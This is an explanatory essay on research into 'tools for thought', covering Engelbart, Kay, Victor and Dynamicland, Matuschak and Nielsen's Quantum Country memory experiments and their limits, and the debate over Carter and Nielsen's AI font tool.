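# Tools for thought: research on extending human thinking, and its turn toward AI

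## What a tool for thought is, and why so few are made

A tool for thought is a notation, medium or computer program that changes which thoughts its user can have. Writing, algebra, maps and the spreadsheet are all examples. The phrase comes from computing, where a small number of researchers have hoped since the 1960s that computers would do for thinking what writing, algebra and maps did. Several of them have since complained that this mostly hasn't happened.

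The Hindu-Arabic numerals, 0 to 9, show what the definition requires. Someone adding 72 and 83 uses the fact that 2 + 3 = 5, and so does someone adding 27 and 38, though there the 2 and the 3 mean twenty and thirty. A digit's value depends on its position, but the rule for adding digits is the same in every position, so anyone who has learned a small table of sums can add numbers of any length on paper. People using Roman numerals had to switch to an abacus, as the interface designer Bret Victor observed in *The Humane Representation of Thought* (2014).

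The example is important to Andy Matuschak, who worked on the iPhone's interface at Apple, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist who did research on quantum computing. In *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?* (2019), the central essay on this subject, they point out that the addition rule works in every position because of deep facts about numbers, such as that the order and grouping of the numbers in a sum don't affect the total, so whoever found the design had also found some mathematics. They admit that the story is fanciful as history, since the Babylonians and the Greeks already had many of the ideas.

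The spreadsheet is a more recent case. Bookkeepers had ruled paper into rows and columns for centuries. Dan Bricklin's program VisiCalc added the formula cell, which, as Matuschak explained in *Tools for thought* (2021), holds an expression referring to other cells and otherwise behaves like any other cell. When one number changes, everything that depends on it changes too, so asking "what if rents rise?" takes a keystroke instead of an afternoon.

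A medium for thought is an environment of objects and actions to think in. Adobe Illustrator, a drawing program, is a medium, and the pen inside it is a tool. To qualify as either, software must give people new mental representations (ways of picturing a thing) and new operations to perform on them. Ordinary productivity software doesn't do this. A program that files expense claims, for example, saves time but doesn't change how its user thinks about expenses.

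Some familiar programs are hard to classify as tools for thought. Photoshop seems to qualify, since its users learn to treat a picture as a stack of layers that they can change separately, and Matuschak and Nielsen count it among the transformative tools of modern times. They also list Google Search as a significant tool for thought, which is more doubtful by their own test. A search engine changes what people can find out, but it is hard to name a new mental operation that its users have acquired.

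Many people now use "tools for thought" to mean note-linking apps such as Roam Research, in which users write short notes and connect them to one another. Investors use the phrase as a product category. The designer Maggie Appleton, in *Tools for Thought as Cultural Practices, not Computational Objects*, asks how the phrase came to mean software when nothing in it mentions computers. Her own examples, nearly all centuries older than the computer, include epic poetry, the Socratic method and the songlines of Aboriginal Australians, who remember law, geography and history by singing their way along paths through the landscape. She argues that the phrase grew up inside one community, largely white American men around a few technical universities and Californian laboratories, for whom the computer was essential from the start. Philosophers and cognitive scientists had long studied how people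 think with objects around them, but the computing community rarely cited them.

It is unclear whether linking notes changes anyone's thinking. In *Ratcheting progress in tools for thought*, Matuschak describes looking for research on the foundations of outlining programs, which are closely related to note-linking programs, and being shocked at how little he found.

### From Engelbart to Dynamicland

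The founding document is *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report that Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote for the US Air Force. It set out the aim now called intelligence augmentation, which is to use computers to extend people's ability to understand complex situations and solve problems in them. Engelbart doubted that raw intelligence was what held people back. He argued that culture extends a person's small native abilities through artifacts, language, methodology and training. He thought a better machine alone would not be enough, and that the whole system of a trained person with their artifacts, language and methodology had to be improved.

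Engelbart illustrated his vision with an architect working at a screen three feet across, with a computer as "clerk". The architect sketches an excavation into a hillside, specifies a slab and walls, and looks at the result from any angle. The computer calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect's lists of considerations grow into a linked structure that records the thinking behind the design, and another architect can load it, explore it and add notes. The architect makes the design decisions throughout. When asked in 2006 how much of his vision had come about, Engelbart jokingly answered about 2.8 percent.

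Kenneth Iverson's Turing Award lecture, *Notation as a tool of thought* (1980), proposed a single language that would combine the strengths of mathematical notation with those of programming languages, which a machine can execute and which can express any procedure. APL, the programming language he created, was his attempt at one. Iverson thought a good notation should easily express the constructs that arise in problems, be suggestive, keep detail out of the way, be economical, and lend itself to formal proof. The Hindu-Arabic digits do well on most of these criteria.

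Alan Kay wanted the personal computer to be a medium. He took from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan the idea that printing transformed society by changing how readers thought, not just by supplying more books. He concluded that a personal computer might likewise "change the thought patterns of an entire civilization". In *User Interface*, Kay argued that interface design proper began when computer designers noticed that their users had minds and that understanding those minds would change everything about the machine. His group at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) worked towards the Dynabook, a personal computer for children. In *Tracing the Dynabook*, Maxwell (2006) credits that research with the two ideas that came to dominate computing, the graphical interface and object-oriented programming.

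Victor, a generation later, has mostly worked on how people represent things that move and change. His talk *Inventing on Principle* (2012) is based on the principle that creators need an immediate connection to what they are making. Its plainest demonstration uses binary search, the standard method for finding an item in a sorted list, which looks in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the item, and repeats. Programmers normally can't see what this code does as they write it, so they simulate the machine in their heads.

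In Victor's prototype, the code sits on the left and a worked example runs on the right as he types. He supplies the list a, b, c, d, e, f and looks for d. The lower bound appears as 0 and the upper as 5. When he types the formula for the midpoint, he sees 2.5, which cannot be a position in a list, so he rounds down, fixing the bug seconds after he made it. When he adds the loop, each pass appears as its own column, and he can see the program find c, which is too early, then e, which is too late, and then d. Next he tries g, which is not in the list, and the columns go on without end. Reading across them, he sees the lower bound pass the upper one, realises that the search should give up at that point, and adds the condition. The talk shows what such an environment could be like, but it uses only small programs and reports no trial with other programmers, so it is unclear how much the environment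 would help with large programs.

By 2014 Victor wanted to abandon the screen altogether. *The Humane Representation of Thought* begins with William Playfair, who in 1786 drew England's trade figures as a line, with time running across the page and money up it. Economic data had previously been presented in tables. Playfair's chart let people apply their skill at reading maps to a new subject, and Victor thinks good representations generally work this way. He complains that print, and then computers, put most such skills out of use. A book has weight and a place on a shelf, and a pen can switch from words to drawing, but a glass screen with a keyboard leaves people little to do except read and type symbols. Victor calls this a cage. He proposes a "dynamic medium" of physical things that can simulate, respond to touch and exchange information. He offers it as a guidepost for forty years ahead,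 and supports it more with historical examples and analogy than with measurement.

Dynamicland is his attempt to build it. From 2017 until the Covid pandemic, it was a shared workspace in Oakland, California. *At Dynamicland, The Building Is The Computer*, Tashian's account of a visit, describes pipe cleaners, crayons and felt tokens on the tables. Dynamicland's computing system, Realtalk, attaches programs to ordinary objects. Cameras recognise a marked card or game piece, its program reacts to what lies nearby, and projectors display text and images on the table. Dynamicland reports about a thousand participants and hundreds of projects from the Oakland years, and is preparing a "dynamic library" in Berkeley that it hopes to open gradually in 2027. *The communal science lab*, by Victor, Iannini and Douglas, describes a collaboration with a pharmacology department at the University of California,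 San Francisco, that aims to let scientists build and explore models side by side.

### Why firms seldom make them

Matuschak and Nielsen admired all these people and wanted to know why so few had followed. Their argument depends on there being big ideas left to find, which they concede nobody can prove. A sceptic would say that the technology industry's many clever, well-funded people would have found them by now. Matuschak and Nielsen reply that people have hardly tried, and that when small groups did try, at PARC or Dynamicland, they made fast progress.

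Matuschak and Nielsen argue that the best tools come from what they call insight through making, in which an original idea about the subject shapes a system, serious use of the system yields further original ideas, and the cycle repeats. They mean ideas that are new to everybody, which is much harder to achieve than the toolmaker learning something along the way. Their example is a designer in ancient Rome whose client, a tax collector, wants better numerals. A designer following good modern practice would interview mathematicians, read their work and watch people add. That might improve Roman numerals considerably, but it would not produce place value, because place value was a discovery about numbers that no one interviewed could have supplied.

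So toolmakers should do serious work in the subject themselves, or work very closely with someone who does. The essay's good example is an interactive notebook that the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote out of his own curiosity. It simulates people meeting in pairs and trading, and shows that the starting distribution of wealth matters little in the long run, while the rules of trading matter a lot. A reader who doubts this can change a line of code and look for a counterexample.

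The bad example is Logo, a programming language that Seymour Papert helped create so that children could live among mathematical ideas. These include ideas from differential geometry, the mathematics of curves and surfaces. Matuschak and Nielsen know of no professional geometers who use Logo, and they suspect that it leaves out what matters most in the subject. Logo's defenders answer that it has a low floor and a low ceiling, meaning that anyone can start and nobody expects to do research in it. Matuschak and Nielsen then ask how its makers know that it helps anyone learn the real subject later. Nielsen, who spent several years on research in a neighbouring branch of geometry, has trouble seeing that it would.

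Matuschak and Nielsen's question is a good one, but their test is rougher than they make it sound. Professionals' indifference is weak evidence of what children learn, and the essay has no data on that either. Kay's history is also a reason not to distrust educational toys in general, since by Maxwell's account the personal computer started as a medium for children. But Kay's researchers were doing original work in computing while they built it, which is the condition Matuschak and Nielsen care about most.

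The essay gives an economic reason why firms mostly don't hire such people. A new interface idea takes years to find but is easy to copy. That makes it roughly a public good, meaning that its inventor cannot keep others from using it and one person's use leaves no less for the next. Adobe paid for the research behind Illustrator, but the rival design programs Sketch and later Figma took over many of the best ideas and much of the market. Apple spent years on multi-touch screens, and Matuschak notes in *Novel user interface ideas are public goods* that Google copied them in under a year. Patents offer little protection, because a rival can vary an idea enough to avoid infringing them. So companies invest less in such ideas than the ideas are worth to society, and they have no reason to take on the slow research that deep ones require.

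Video game studios constantly invent new interfaces, even though rivals copy those too, because many games earn most of their revenue in the first few months, before copying can do much harm. Copying sometimes hurts them anyway. The puzzle game *Threes* took more than a year to make, near-copies appeared within days, and one of them, *2048*, became far more successful. Adobe earns its money over decades, by getting schools to teach its programs and design departments to standardise on them, so new ideas are less central to its advantage and get less of its budget. Toolmakers can't simply switch to the games model, because a player may spend a few dozen hours on a game and move on, whereas a tool for thought becomes more useful with years of practice.

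The mechanism is plausible, though the essay supports it only with cases and doesn't estimate how much investment is lost. Matuschak records a counterpoint from Conor White-Sullivan, a founder of Roam Research, that Figma had to be ten times better, in a neglected corner of the market, to win a quarter of it from Adobe after thirty years. If copying an idea gets a rival only that far, inventors keep more of the value than the argument implies. But they keep it through customers' habits and training, so Adobe's safest investment is still in sales, and Matuschak's worry still applies.

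### The wager on AGI

Friends kept asking Matuschak and Nielsen why they didn't work on brain-computer interfaces or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Nielsen had already written a book on AI before choosing tools for thought. They found it plausible that over the next few decades work on tools for thought would be more important than work on either alternative. They also thought it nearly certain that one more person or dollar would achieve vastly more in tools for thought, because the other two fields were already so fashionable and well funded.

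Their reasons are mainly historical. AGI and brain interfaces have fairly definite goals, which suits an industry that works to targets and deadlines. But no one set out to invent language, and as far as anyone knows, writing and printing came out of open-ended exploration. Even the computer emerged from questions about logic and proof that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church pursued without aiming to build one. They were less sure about the longer term, when they expected the three fields to merge or contribute to one another. Nielsen and Shan Carter had argued in 2017 that one of the most promising uses of AI was to discover new tools for thought.

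### The wrong standard, and the missing field

In a short review that borrows the essay's title, *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?*, Mark Bernstein objects to the essay's opening complaint that computers have not transformed thought as language and writing did. He writes that this is the wrong standard and that even Engelbart never claimed it. He argues that an invention on the scale of language would take its makers past the singularity, the point at which minds greater than ours take over, and that nobody should assume they would like what they found there. He suggests aiming for something as transformative as bookkeeping or library shelving.

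Matuschak and Nielsen partly concede the point. Their definition of "transformative" requires only that an easy change in practice bring a very large change in results, and they count Photoshop and the drafting program AutoCAD. Bookkeeping would easily meet that definition. Bernstein's standard also has the advantage that someone could tell within a working lifetime whether a tool had met it. Bernstein, who makes the note-taking program Tinderbox, lists researchers the essay leaves out, including Ted Nelson and Catherine Marshall. He also doubts that the meaningful work happens in companies like Adobe, though he admits that this is what someone in his position would say. If he is right, small research budgets at large firms are weaker evidence of a general shortage. He does accept what he takes to be the essay's central ideas, that emotion matters to learning and that tools must develop alongside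 original creative work.

Matuschak's own objection is harder to answer. He argues in *Ratcheting progress* that people are making tools for thought but don't form a field, because their work does not accumulate. A field would need people to find a strong idea about a subject or thinking, build a system that embodies it, watch others use it for things they care about, work out the general lesson, and publish it so that others can build on it. Academics tend to study their systems in artificial settings. Companies watch real use closely, but they do so to improve the product, and they seldom publish theories or throw out a working design to try a different one. Independent tinkerers post a striking prototype and move on.

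He names Victor as the classic modern exception. Victor's early interactive essays led to further prototypes and eventually, because he was frustrated with screens, to Dynamicland. Even there the last step is incomplete, because Dynamicland has not yet published a detailed account of how Realtalk works. It also warns that other people's projects modelled on Realtalk give no insight into it.

It is unclear how far the cycle could ever become routine. In his 2021 letter, Matuschak concluded that collective progress in this field looks more like progress in a design discipline than in a science. People share patterns, principles and sometimes experimental findings, but they have no set method for inventing a new abstraction like the formula cell. By then, he and Nielsen had spent more than two years running the cycle themselves on a quantum computing textbook with built-in memory practice.

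## A textbook that trains memory, and what its experiments showed

The textbook is Quantum Country, a free website that Matuschak and Nielsen launched in 2019. Nielsen had often helped students with quantum mechanics, and had noticed that those who thought they were stuck on something deep were usually just unsure of the notation. Someone with a technical background can manage most of the ideas one at a time. But a beginner meets qubits (the quantum version of bits), several kinds of gate and a new vector notation in quick succession, and every later page requires fluency in all of them. Matuschak and Nielsen wanted a text that made these things almost effortless to remember. They called the format a mnemonic medium, meaning an explanatory text with spaced-repetition questions written by its author and built into the reading.

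Spaced repetition means testing recall at intervals that lengthen after each success and shorten after each failure. It works because each successful recall slows later forgetting, so the next test can wait longer. Language learners and medical students already used it through flashcard programs such as Anki, mostly for vocabulary and simple facts. Matuschak and Nielsen thought it could also help people learn abstract ideas.

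### How the book works

The first chapter has about 20,000 words and 112 questions. Every few minutes the reader comes to a small set of questions, thinks of an answer to each, reveals the correct answer and marks their own attempt as remembered or forgotten. A question typically takes six seconds. The computer doesn't check the answers, because typing them could easily take two to four times as long. Multiple choice would be quick, but Matuschak thinks it does much less for memory, since the reader only has to pick an answer instead of producing one.

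A few days later, an email invites the reader to a review session. In the schedule the 2019 essay describes, a question answered correctly in the text comes back after five days, then two weeks, then a month. After five successful reviews, the interval is four months. If the reader gets a question wrong, its interval drops one step, for instance from two weeks to five days.

Good questions are harder to get right than the schedule. Each should test one idea. In *Spaced repetition memory prompts should usually focus on one atomic unit*, Matuschak gives the example "How do I cook peas sous vide?" The answer, 18 minutes at 70°C, contains two facts, and he frequently forgets such answers. He adds that research on testing is less clear about how complex a question should be. The first questions in a chapter should be trivial. In *Avoid orphan spaced repetition memory prompts*, Matuschak also advises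 against "orphan" questions, which are unconnected to anything else the reader thinks about, because they come to feel like a chore and daily life never reinforces them.

Nielsen had argued that people must write their own questions, since writing them is part of understanding the material. Quantum Country instead gives all readers questions written by an expert in both the subject and the technique, because writing good questions takes skill and is tiring even for people who have it. Matuschak and Nielsen guess, based only on informal feedback from users, that better questions make up for what readers lose by not writing their own.

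### What an hour and a half of review buys

Their main measure is "demonstrated retention", which for a single question is the longest gap between a successful review and the review before it. Someone who gets a question right thirty days after last seeing it has demonstrated thirty days' retention.

After six repetitions of all 112 questions, most readers had a total of around 6,000 days, or about 54 days per question. The reviews took about 95 minutes altogether, or about 51 seconds per question over six attempts, on top of roughly four hours of reading. After the first review, the average had been just over two days per question, so Matuschak and Nielsen described the returns as exponential, with each extra minute of review extending memory more than the last.

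Matuschak later decided that this picture was misleading. As he explains in *Plots of demonstrated retention exaggerate exponential benefit of practice*, the review schedule largely determines the result. A reader who could have remembered an answer for two months gets credit for only five days if the system tests them after five days. The 54 days are therefore a lower limit on how long these readers could remember, and the curve is steep partly because of the schedule. The same doubt appears in the 2019 essay, which raises the question of what would happen if the first review came after two months.

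In 2021 Matuschak gave groups of new readers different waits before their first review, from a week to two months or more. However long the wait, the median reader reported forgetting roughly 15% of the questions, according to *Quantum Country users seem to forget most prompts quite slowly*. He thinks this is mostly because many of the questions are easy. Readers forget the hard ones quickly, and even a one-day wait was too long to keep recall of those at 90%.

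But few readers in the long-interval groups came back. Matuschak's *Longer initial intervals produce much lower completion rates* reports that 22 of the 62 readers in the one-week group who finished the questions in the text went on to complete a full first round of review. In the two-month group, 5 of 74 did. Those five were probably unusually conscientious, so their results make forgetting look slower than it is. The result also suggests that frequent early reviews help keep readers, whatever their effect on memory.

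### The controlled tests

None of this shows what readers would have remembered without reviewing. Matuschak and Nielsen first tested that in 2019, in what they call an informal experiment. Everyone answered eight chosen questions while reading. Sixteen readers then reviewed them on the usual schedule, while 25 didn't see them again for at least two weeks. Those who reviewed improved from 89% correct to 96%, while the delayed readers fell from 91% to 87%. Forty percent of the delayed readers got worse, and none of those who reviewed did.

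The four-point fall could easily be due to chance, since the margins of error on those two figures are four and five points. The true margins are wider, because the calculation treats eight answers from one person as if they came from eight people. The final gap between 96% and 87% is stronger evidence, though it comes from only 41 readers. The delayed readers were still practising the other questions, some of which covered the same material, and this probably made the gap smaller.

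The second test, which Matuschak describes in *2020-01 Quantum Country efficacy experiment*, was better. For some readers, he removed a set of nine questions attached to a passage on which matrices preserve the length of a vector. He chose that set because it overlapped little with the others and nothing in the text referred to it. The site split newly registered readers into three groups. The control group had the nine questions as usual. The other two read the passage without them and first saw them in review, one group after five days and the other after a month.

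At one month, most of the control group got all nine right, and almost nobody missed more than two. Matuschak reports in *Without review, most Quantum Country readers forget at least a third* that most readers in the group that had never practised them missed at least three, and about a third missed five or more. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of practice a little, because the plan was to discard control readers who had reviewed the set fewer than twice, and there was no equivalent way to remove less diligent readers from the other group.

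The awkward result came from the five-day group.

| Group | Readers | When they answered | Average correct, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 122 | While reading | 6.6 |
| Control | 122 | First review, five days later | 7.0 |
| Withheld for five days | 78 | Five days after reading | 5.4 |
| Withheld for a month | 131 | A month after reading | 6.1 |

Readers who hadn't practised the questions did about as well after a month (a median of six right) as after five days (a median of five). If the experiment had been measuring forgetting, the one-month readers should have done worse. In *Accuracy rates for withheld Quantum Country questions were roughly equal*, Matuschak says he controlled for the obvious effects of people dropping out. He suspects that practice on the chapter's other questions taught some of the same material. On one question, about the length of a quantum state in Dirac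 notation, the share of readers who answered correctly was more than twice as high after a month as after five days.

In the top row of the table, control readers who had just read the passage missed more than two of the nine questions on average. So a month later, many of the unpractised readers' errors were probably about material they had never learned. "Forget", in the title of Matuschak's note on the one-month result, is therefore too strong, and he concedes in the note that he seems mainly to have measured an effect of practice.

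*How Might We Learn?* (Matuschak, 2024), a talk on learning and AI, presented a neater comparison of what readers remembered after one month. Among readers who had no practice, most missed the three hardest of the nine questions, about 30% missed the middle three, and about 15% missed the easiest three. A second group, who practised while reading and retried any missed questions the next day, did noticeably better. A third group also had one more round a week after reading, and at least 90% of them got each question right. At six seconds a question, that extra round takes less than a minute. It most helped the quarter of readers who had missed the most questions while reading. In that quarter, those with no practice forgot two thirds of the nine questions, about half of those who had practised only in the text forgot about half the questions, and those who had the extra round did quite well.

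But the comparison combines two experiments. Matuschak says in *In-essay Quantum Country prompts boost performance on first repetition* that the unpractised readers came from the 2020 test and the readers who had practised only in the text came from the 2021 test. He reports that recall on the two hardest questions rose from 42% without practice to about 70% with it, while recall on the easiest rose from 89% to 91%. Only 14 of the 69 readers who finished the text on the one-month schedule completed a full round of review, so some of the improvement may reflect which readers remained. The direction of the effect is still believable because the 2020 groups differed in the same direction, but the exact sizes are less certain.

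### How far the results reach

In *Effects of the mnemonic medium on reader memory*, last updated in July 2023, Matuschak assesses the evidence for his own work. He claims strong evidence that readers who complete the reviews remember what they read, moderate evidence that the reviews take little time, and only "emerging" evidence that readers would remember much less without the reviews. He had no evidence yet that the effect carries over to other subjects.

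This seems about right, but only a small minority of readers complete the reviews. Of 10,081 people who registered under one schedule, 2,076 finished the questions in the first chapter and 979 finished at least one review session. Anyone who gets that far in a course on quantum computing is presumably keen, and some already knew the subject, including one enthusiastic user with a doctorate in it. The controlled tests compare such readers with one another, so they can't show how the format would affect the nine in ten who left, or students required to take the course.

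The readers also graded themselves, and the book tells them they can mark a wrong answer correct if they feel like it. At least a quarter reported perfect recall while reading, which Matuschak finds hard to believe in *To what extent do people "lie" when self-grading spaced repetition prompts?* He points out that readers who saw the withheld questions for the first time admitted to missing many, so the grades do carry information. He worries more that people grade less strictly as a question becomes familiar, which would inflate the practised group's scores in every test described above.

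A deeper problem is that readers can remember the answer to a question about quantum mechanics without being able to do any. Matuschak argues in *Recall rates are a misleading proxy for more meaningful goals of the mnemonic medium* that the aim was always to help people do things they care about, and that nobody yet knows whether better recall achieves this. He admits elsewhere that he has repeatedly fallen back on memory curves because depth of understanding is so hard to measure. The evidence about what readers can do afterwards is mostly anecdotal. One user expected to be lost ten minutes into a technical seminar but followed it for 40 or 45 because the matrices looked familiar. In a reply recorded in Matuschak's *Impact of mnemonic medium on downstream learning*, a student taking a quantum computing class said that he had retained the definitions of the gates. He wasn't sure that this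 had helped with his problem sets, except that he never got stuck on "small" hurdles.

The few attempts in other subjects were discouraging, though they weren't controlled tests of memory. For 97% of the questions in Quantum Country, readers answered correctly more than half the time on their first try. Matuschak found in *It's particularly difficult to write consistently-remembered prompts for non-technical mnemonic texts* that several non-technical essays in the same format did much worse. Readers missed the worst questions in those essays more than 70% of the time. A microeconomics course came closer to Quantum Country's results, so the problem may be with subjects that lack precise definitions.

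It may also lie in the format. The book expects readers to memorise whatever its authors thought important, in the authors' words. In *The initial mnemonic medium is implicitly authoritarian in premise*, Matuschak complains that readers can't even delete a question they have collected. Beginners in an established field may be happy to defer in this way, but most other readers aren't. In *A primitive for enabling environments* (2024), he says the project's most important lesson is that self-motivated adults rarely want to study whatever an author tells them to. The letter offers no trial in another subject, but he writes that, in his experience, these systems work less well the further the material gets from simple facts.

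### "I can look it up"

Many people dislike the idea, and Matuschak and Nielsen report that some are "repulsed" by it. In their caricature of the complaint, facts are on the internet, only dull people memorise them, and understanding and creativity are what matter.

They reply that people can't think fluently about a subject while they are unsure of every third word. Looking up one word is easy, but looking up every third one makes the sentence impossible to follow. Someone trying to write a sonnet in French with a vocabulary of 200 words may blame the theme or the imagery, when the real trouble is their small vocabulary. Once the basics come without effort, the reader has attention left for the concepts. One user found Quantum Country unexpectedly relaxing because she no longer worried about whether she would remember, and spent more of her time on conceptual issues.

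Matuschak and Nielsen also cite 1970s research on chess by Herbert Simon and his collaborators. A chess master knows roughly 25,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, and recognising them on the board makes it possible to reason about whole groups of pieces at once. Physicists who say they chose physics to avoid memorising things turn out, in conversation, to have memorised an enormous amount.

The reply is convincing about vocabulary and notation but less so as a defence of flashcards, because chess masters learned their patterns by playing and analysing games for years. A related objection is that people should let real projects repeat whatever is worth remembering. Matuschak and Nielsen grant much of this. They say it is a mistake to memorise the details of a programming language for one small project, and that an ideal system might prompt people while they work. But they point out that someone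 learning French who knows no French speakers could wait a long time for natural practice, and that even with speakers around, the awkward early stage puts many people off.

The objectors are also right about some of the questions. In an excerpt from *Quantum Country in-essay question accuracy measures*, the question with the lowest score, 41% correct on the first attempt, asks who has made progress on using quantum computers to simulate quantum field theory. A reader who needs that name can look it up.

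### Where the questions fall short

Matuschak has used such a system for years. He spends about ten minutes a day on it, enough to maintain thousands of questions, and says it makes his life more rewarding. His list of its faults in the 2024 talk is harsher than most of the sceptics' criticism.

After a few reviews he recognises the wording of a question and answers without thinking about what it means, which feels like parroting. He suspects that the memory is brittle, and that he can recall it only when cued exactly as he practised. High recall scores can't rule this out, because the test uses the same wording as the practice. The questions are also rather abstract, so when he faces a real problem he doesn't always see which knowledge applies or how to adapt it.

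The questions also stay the same for years unless someone rewrites them, though they ought to become harder and draw in other ideas as readers learn more. His later work on AI-written questions began partly from this complaint.

The last fault is that the practice is too often disconnected from why he wanted to learn. Someone studying signal processing for their own creative project ends up answering generic textbook questions unless they are careful.

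## AI that extends thinking and AI that replaces it

Matuschak later turned to AI to fix these faults, with designs in which software explains the material and writes the practice questions. This raises a question Nielsen had written about before the textbook appeared: when a computer does part of the thinking, does its user become able to think new things or just get an answer?

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) distinguished two ways of using a computer. Cognitive outsourcing means giving a machine a problem and getting back an answer, such as the best move in a game of Go. Cognitive transformation means making a machine's new representations and operations part of one's own thinking. Carter and Nielsen thought AI research had mostly pursued outsourcing, while Engelbart's successors pursued transformation. They wanted to use AI for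 transformation too.

### The font tool

Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. A letter drawn on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe, one for each pixel. Their colleague James Wexler trained a neural network on more than 50,000 fonts from the web. It could produce a whole letter from 40 numbers, and changing those numbers changes the font.

To make a bolding tool, Carter and Nielsen averaged the 40-number descriptions of some bold fonts, did the same for some non-bold fonts, and subtracted the second average from the first. The 40 differences form the "bolding vector", which points from ordinary fonts towards bold ones. If *z* is the description of any font and *b* is the bolding vector, the bolder version is roughly *z* + *ab*, where the designer chooses the amount *a*. Users can also make their own tools. For example, they can create a serif control by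 dragging five to ten fonts with serifs (the small strokes at the ends of letters) into one box and five to ten without into another.

This works better than adding pixels all round the letter, which soon fills in the triangle at the top of a capital A. The font tool lowers the crossbar and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, so the triangle stays open. Professional designers do the same to keep the letter legible, but nobody had programmed the rule into the tool.

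Carter and Nielsen thought people would absorb such operations as they had absorbed Photoshop's. A practised Photoshop user can think "apply the clone stamp to that layer", a thought nobody could have had before the program existed. Someone who usually thinks of shoes as "size 11, black" could use a shoe-drawing tool to think about the differences they want, such as a heel or a higher top. They would practise seeing what each change does, and could plan with these ideas or share them with friends. This is plausible, but it rests on the comparison with older software, since Carter and Nielsen report no trial of what the font tool's users learned.

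The tool also had obvious faults. Too much bolding roughened the edges and made the serifs begin to disappear, and many of its fonts had a capital Q with no tail. Models of this kind also learn biases. In some face models, adding a smile makes the face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures. Designers can often correct a bias once they know about it, but Carter and Nielsen could not be sure of finding them all. There was also no good reason to expect one direction to suit every font, since experts embolden serif and sans-serif fonts quite differently.

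Carter and Nielsen expected much better methods to replace these vectors within a few years, and the technique is no longer used to design images. People now mostly describe the picture they want in words. By the essay's own standard this may be a step backwards, since typing a request gives the user no new operation to think with. Matuschak (2026) complained in *Apps and programming*, a talk at MIT, that the industry had crammed machine intelligence into chat interfaces that had barely changed since the chat programs of his teens.

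### Victor's objections

Carter and Nielsen sent a draft of their essay to Victor, who replied on 18 November 2017 in an email that Dynamicland has archived as *Is this the civilization we really want?*. He wrote that his notes might read as oppositional "because, well, I'm opposed." Carter and Nielsen published the essay sixteen days later. They thanked him in it for his feedback and left most of the sentences he had criticized almost unchanged.

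Victor's main objection is to the essay's claim that the tool makes the rule about keeping the triangle open available to the user. He asked whether the tool made the rule available, or only the bolded font. He argued that a tool for augmenting intelligence must leave people with a better understanding of what they are working on. He quoted Alan Kay, who compared most computers to cars, which let their drivers' muscles wither, and wanted them to be like bicycles, which amplify their riders' effort. Victor also cited Sherry Turkle's *Simulation and Its Discontents*, which describes students and practitioners who produced work faster with computational tools but understood less.

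Carter and Nielsen partly concede this. They write that the rule is "merely implicit in the model" and that a better tool would find such rules and show them to the user. Their best answer is that someone who keeps changing fonts and looking at the results will develop an eye for them. The essay gives no evidence for this empirical claim.

In Dynamicland's short version of Victor's test, an abacus user still has the skill when the abacus is taken away, but a calculator leaves its user with no insight. This is stricter than Engelbart's standard, since he cared about what a trained person could do with their tools. Some useful tools could still pass. Someone who loses their spreadsheet can't recalculate a budget in their head, but they may still think about which numbers depend on which.

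Victor also denied that the tool helped ordinary people explore meaningful fonts. It "generates ugly fonts for ordinary people who don't know any better", he wrote, and a good book or class would teach them more. Fonts get much of their meaning from history. When he used Optima in a design at Apple, his boss told him to stop because Apple was not an Italian restaurant or the Munich Olympics. A model that learns only from pixels misses these associations. Carter and Nielsen admit that the results are crude, but their only answer on culture is that people can make meaning by exploring the model. The objection is weaker against current language models, which can explain what Optima brings to mind. Victor would probably reply that meaning also depends on growing up among people.

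Victor also disliked Carter and Nielsen's comparison of the model to a scientific theory. They meant that both reduce many variables to a few and can sometimes predict new cases. Victor answered that scientists care most about the facts that don't fit, because a single wrong prediction can disprove a theory and show where to look next. Carter and Nielsen claim only that the two are similar "in some ways", which is a fair defence. But they treat the missing tail on the Q as a defect to fix, and no one learns anything about type from it, so Victor seems right here. He also doubted that AI and intelligence augmentation had ever really competed for money or researchers. Carter and Nielsen repeat that claim without giving an example.

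Several of Victor's points are about creativity. One of the essay's examples is a drawing program by Zhu and colleagues that takes a few sketched strokes and finds a realistic shoe or landscape to fit them. Victor called this selection, not creation. He thought it was backwards to keep people within the range of realistic images, since invention means leaving what people believe to be natural. The essay's answer is strongest on this point. An interface can include operations that deliberately lead to improbable images, and artists were already making interesting work with imperfect models. Another program, pix2pix, turns outlines into pictures of cats. If the user draws a spiral, which is unlike anything in its training data, the program produces a strange spiral cat that began with the user's idea. Victor was unmoved by a similar cat made of bread, because it belonged to no larger world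 and had no story.

He was angrier about the claim that much of a font designer's work is "competent recombination" of existing practice. He said this didn't describe what he felt when making music or writing an essay, and asked whether an artisan's life improves when they join an assembly line. He also found something repugnant in the idea that one set of parameters could generate Sophocles and another Tolstoy. Carter and Nielsen call their own division between craft and deeper creativity oversimplified, and say that craft still involves many creative choices. They add that the benefit of storytelling often comes more from making the story, and from the relationships this forges, than from the finished story. This is close to Victor's own view, and it seems to weaken the case for generating stories by machine.

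The largest disagreement is about discovery. Carter and Nielsen hoped that future models would find deep principles and present them in forms people could use. They wondered whether someone exploring a model of all painting before cubism might discover cubism. Victor asked why that would be good, when the beauty of cubism lies in what an artist is telling a viewer. If machines discover, recognise and represent the principles, he couldn't see what was left for people to do. Machines might also find different principles from those people would have pursued out of curiosity, need or a sense of beauty.

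Carter and Nielsen's best reply is that people still have to learn to think with whatever the machine finds. Feynman's diagrams mystified physicists in 1948 but later became part of how they reasoned, and a good interface would help people absorb a new principle in the same way. Carter and Nielsen also grant that machines may one day exceed people at all or most cognitive tasks, but say that learning to think in new ways would still be worthwhile, as learning to play chess well is. This answers the worry about purpose but not Victor's last question, which is what happens to a civilisation whose members can no longer discover deep principles for themselves.

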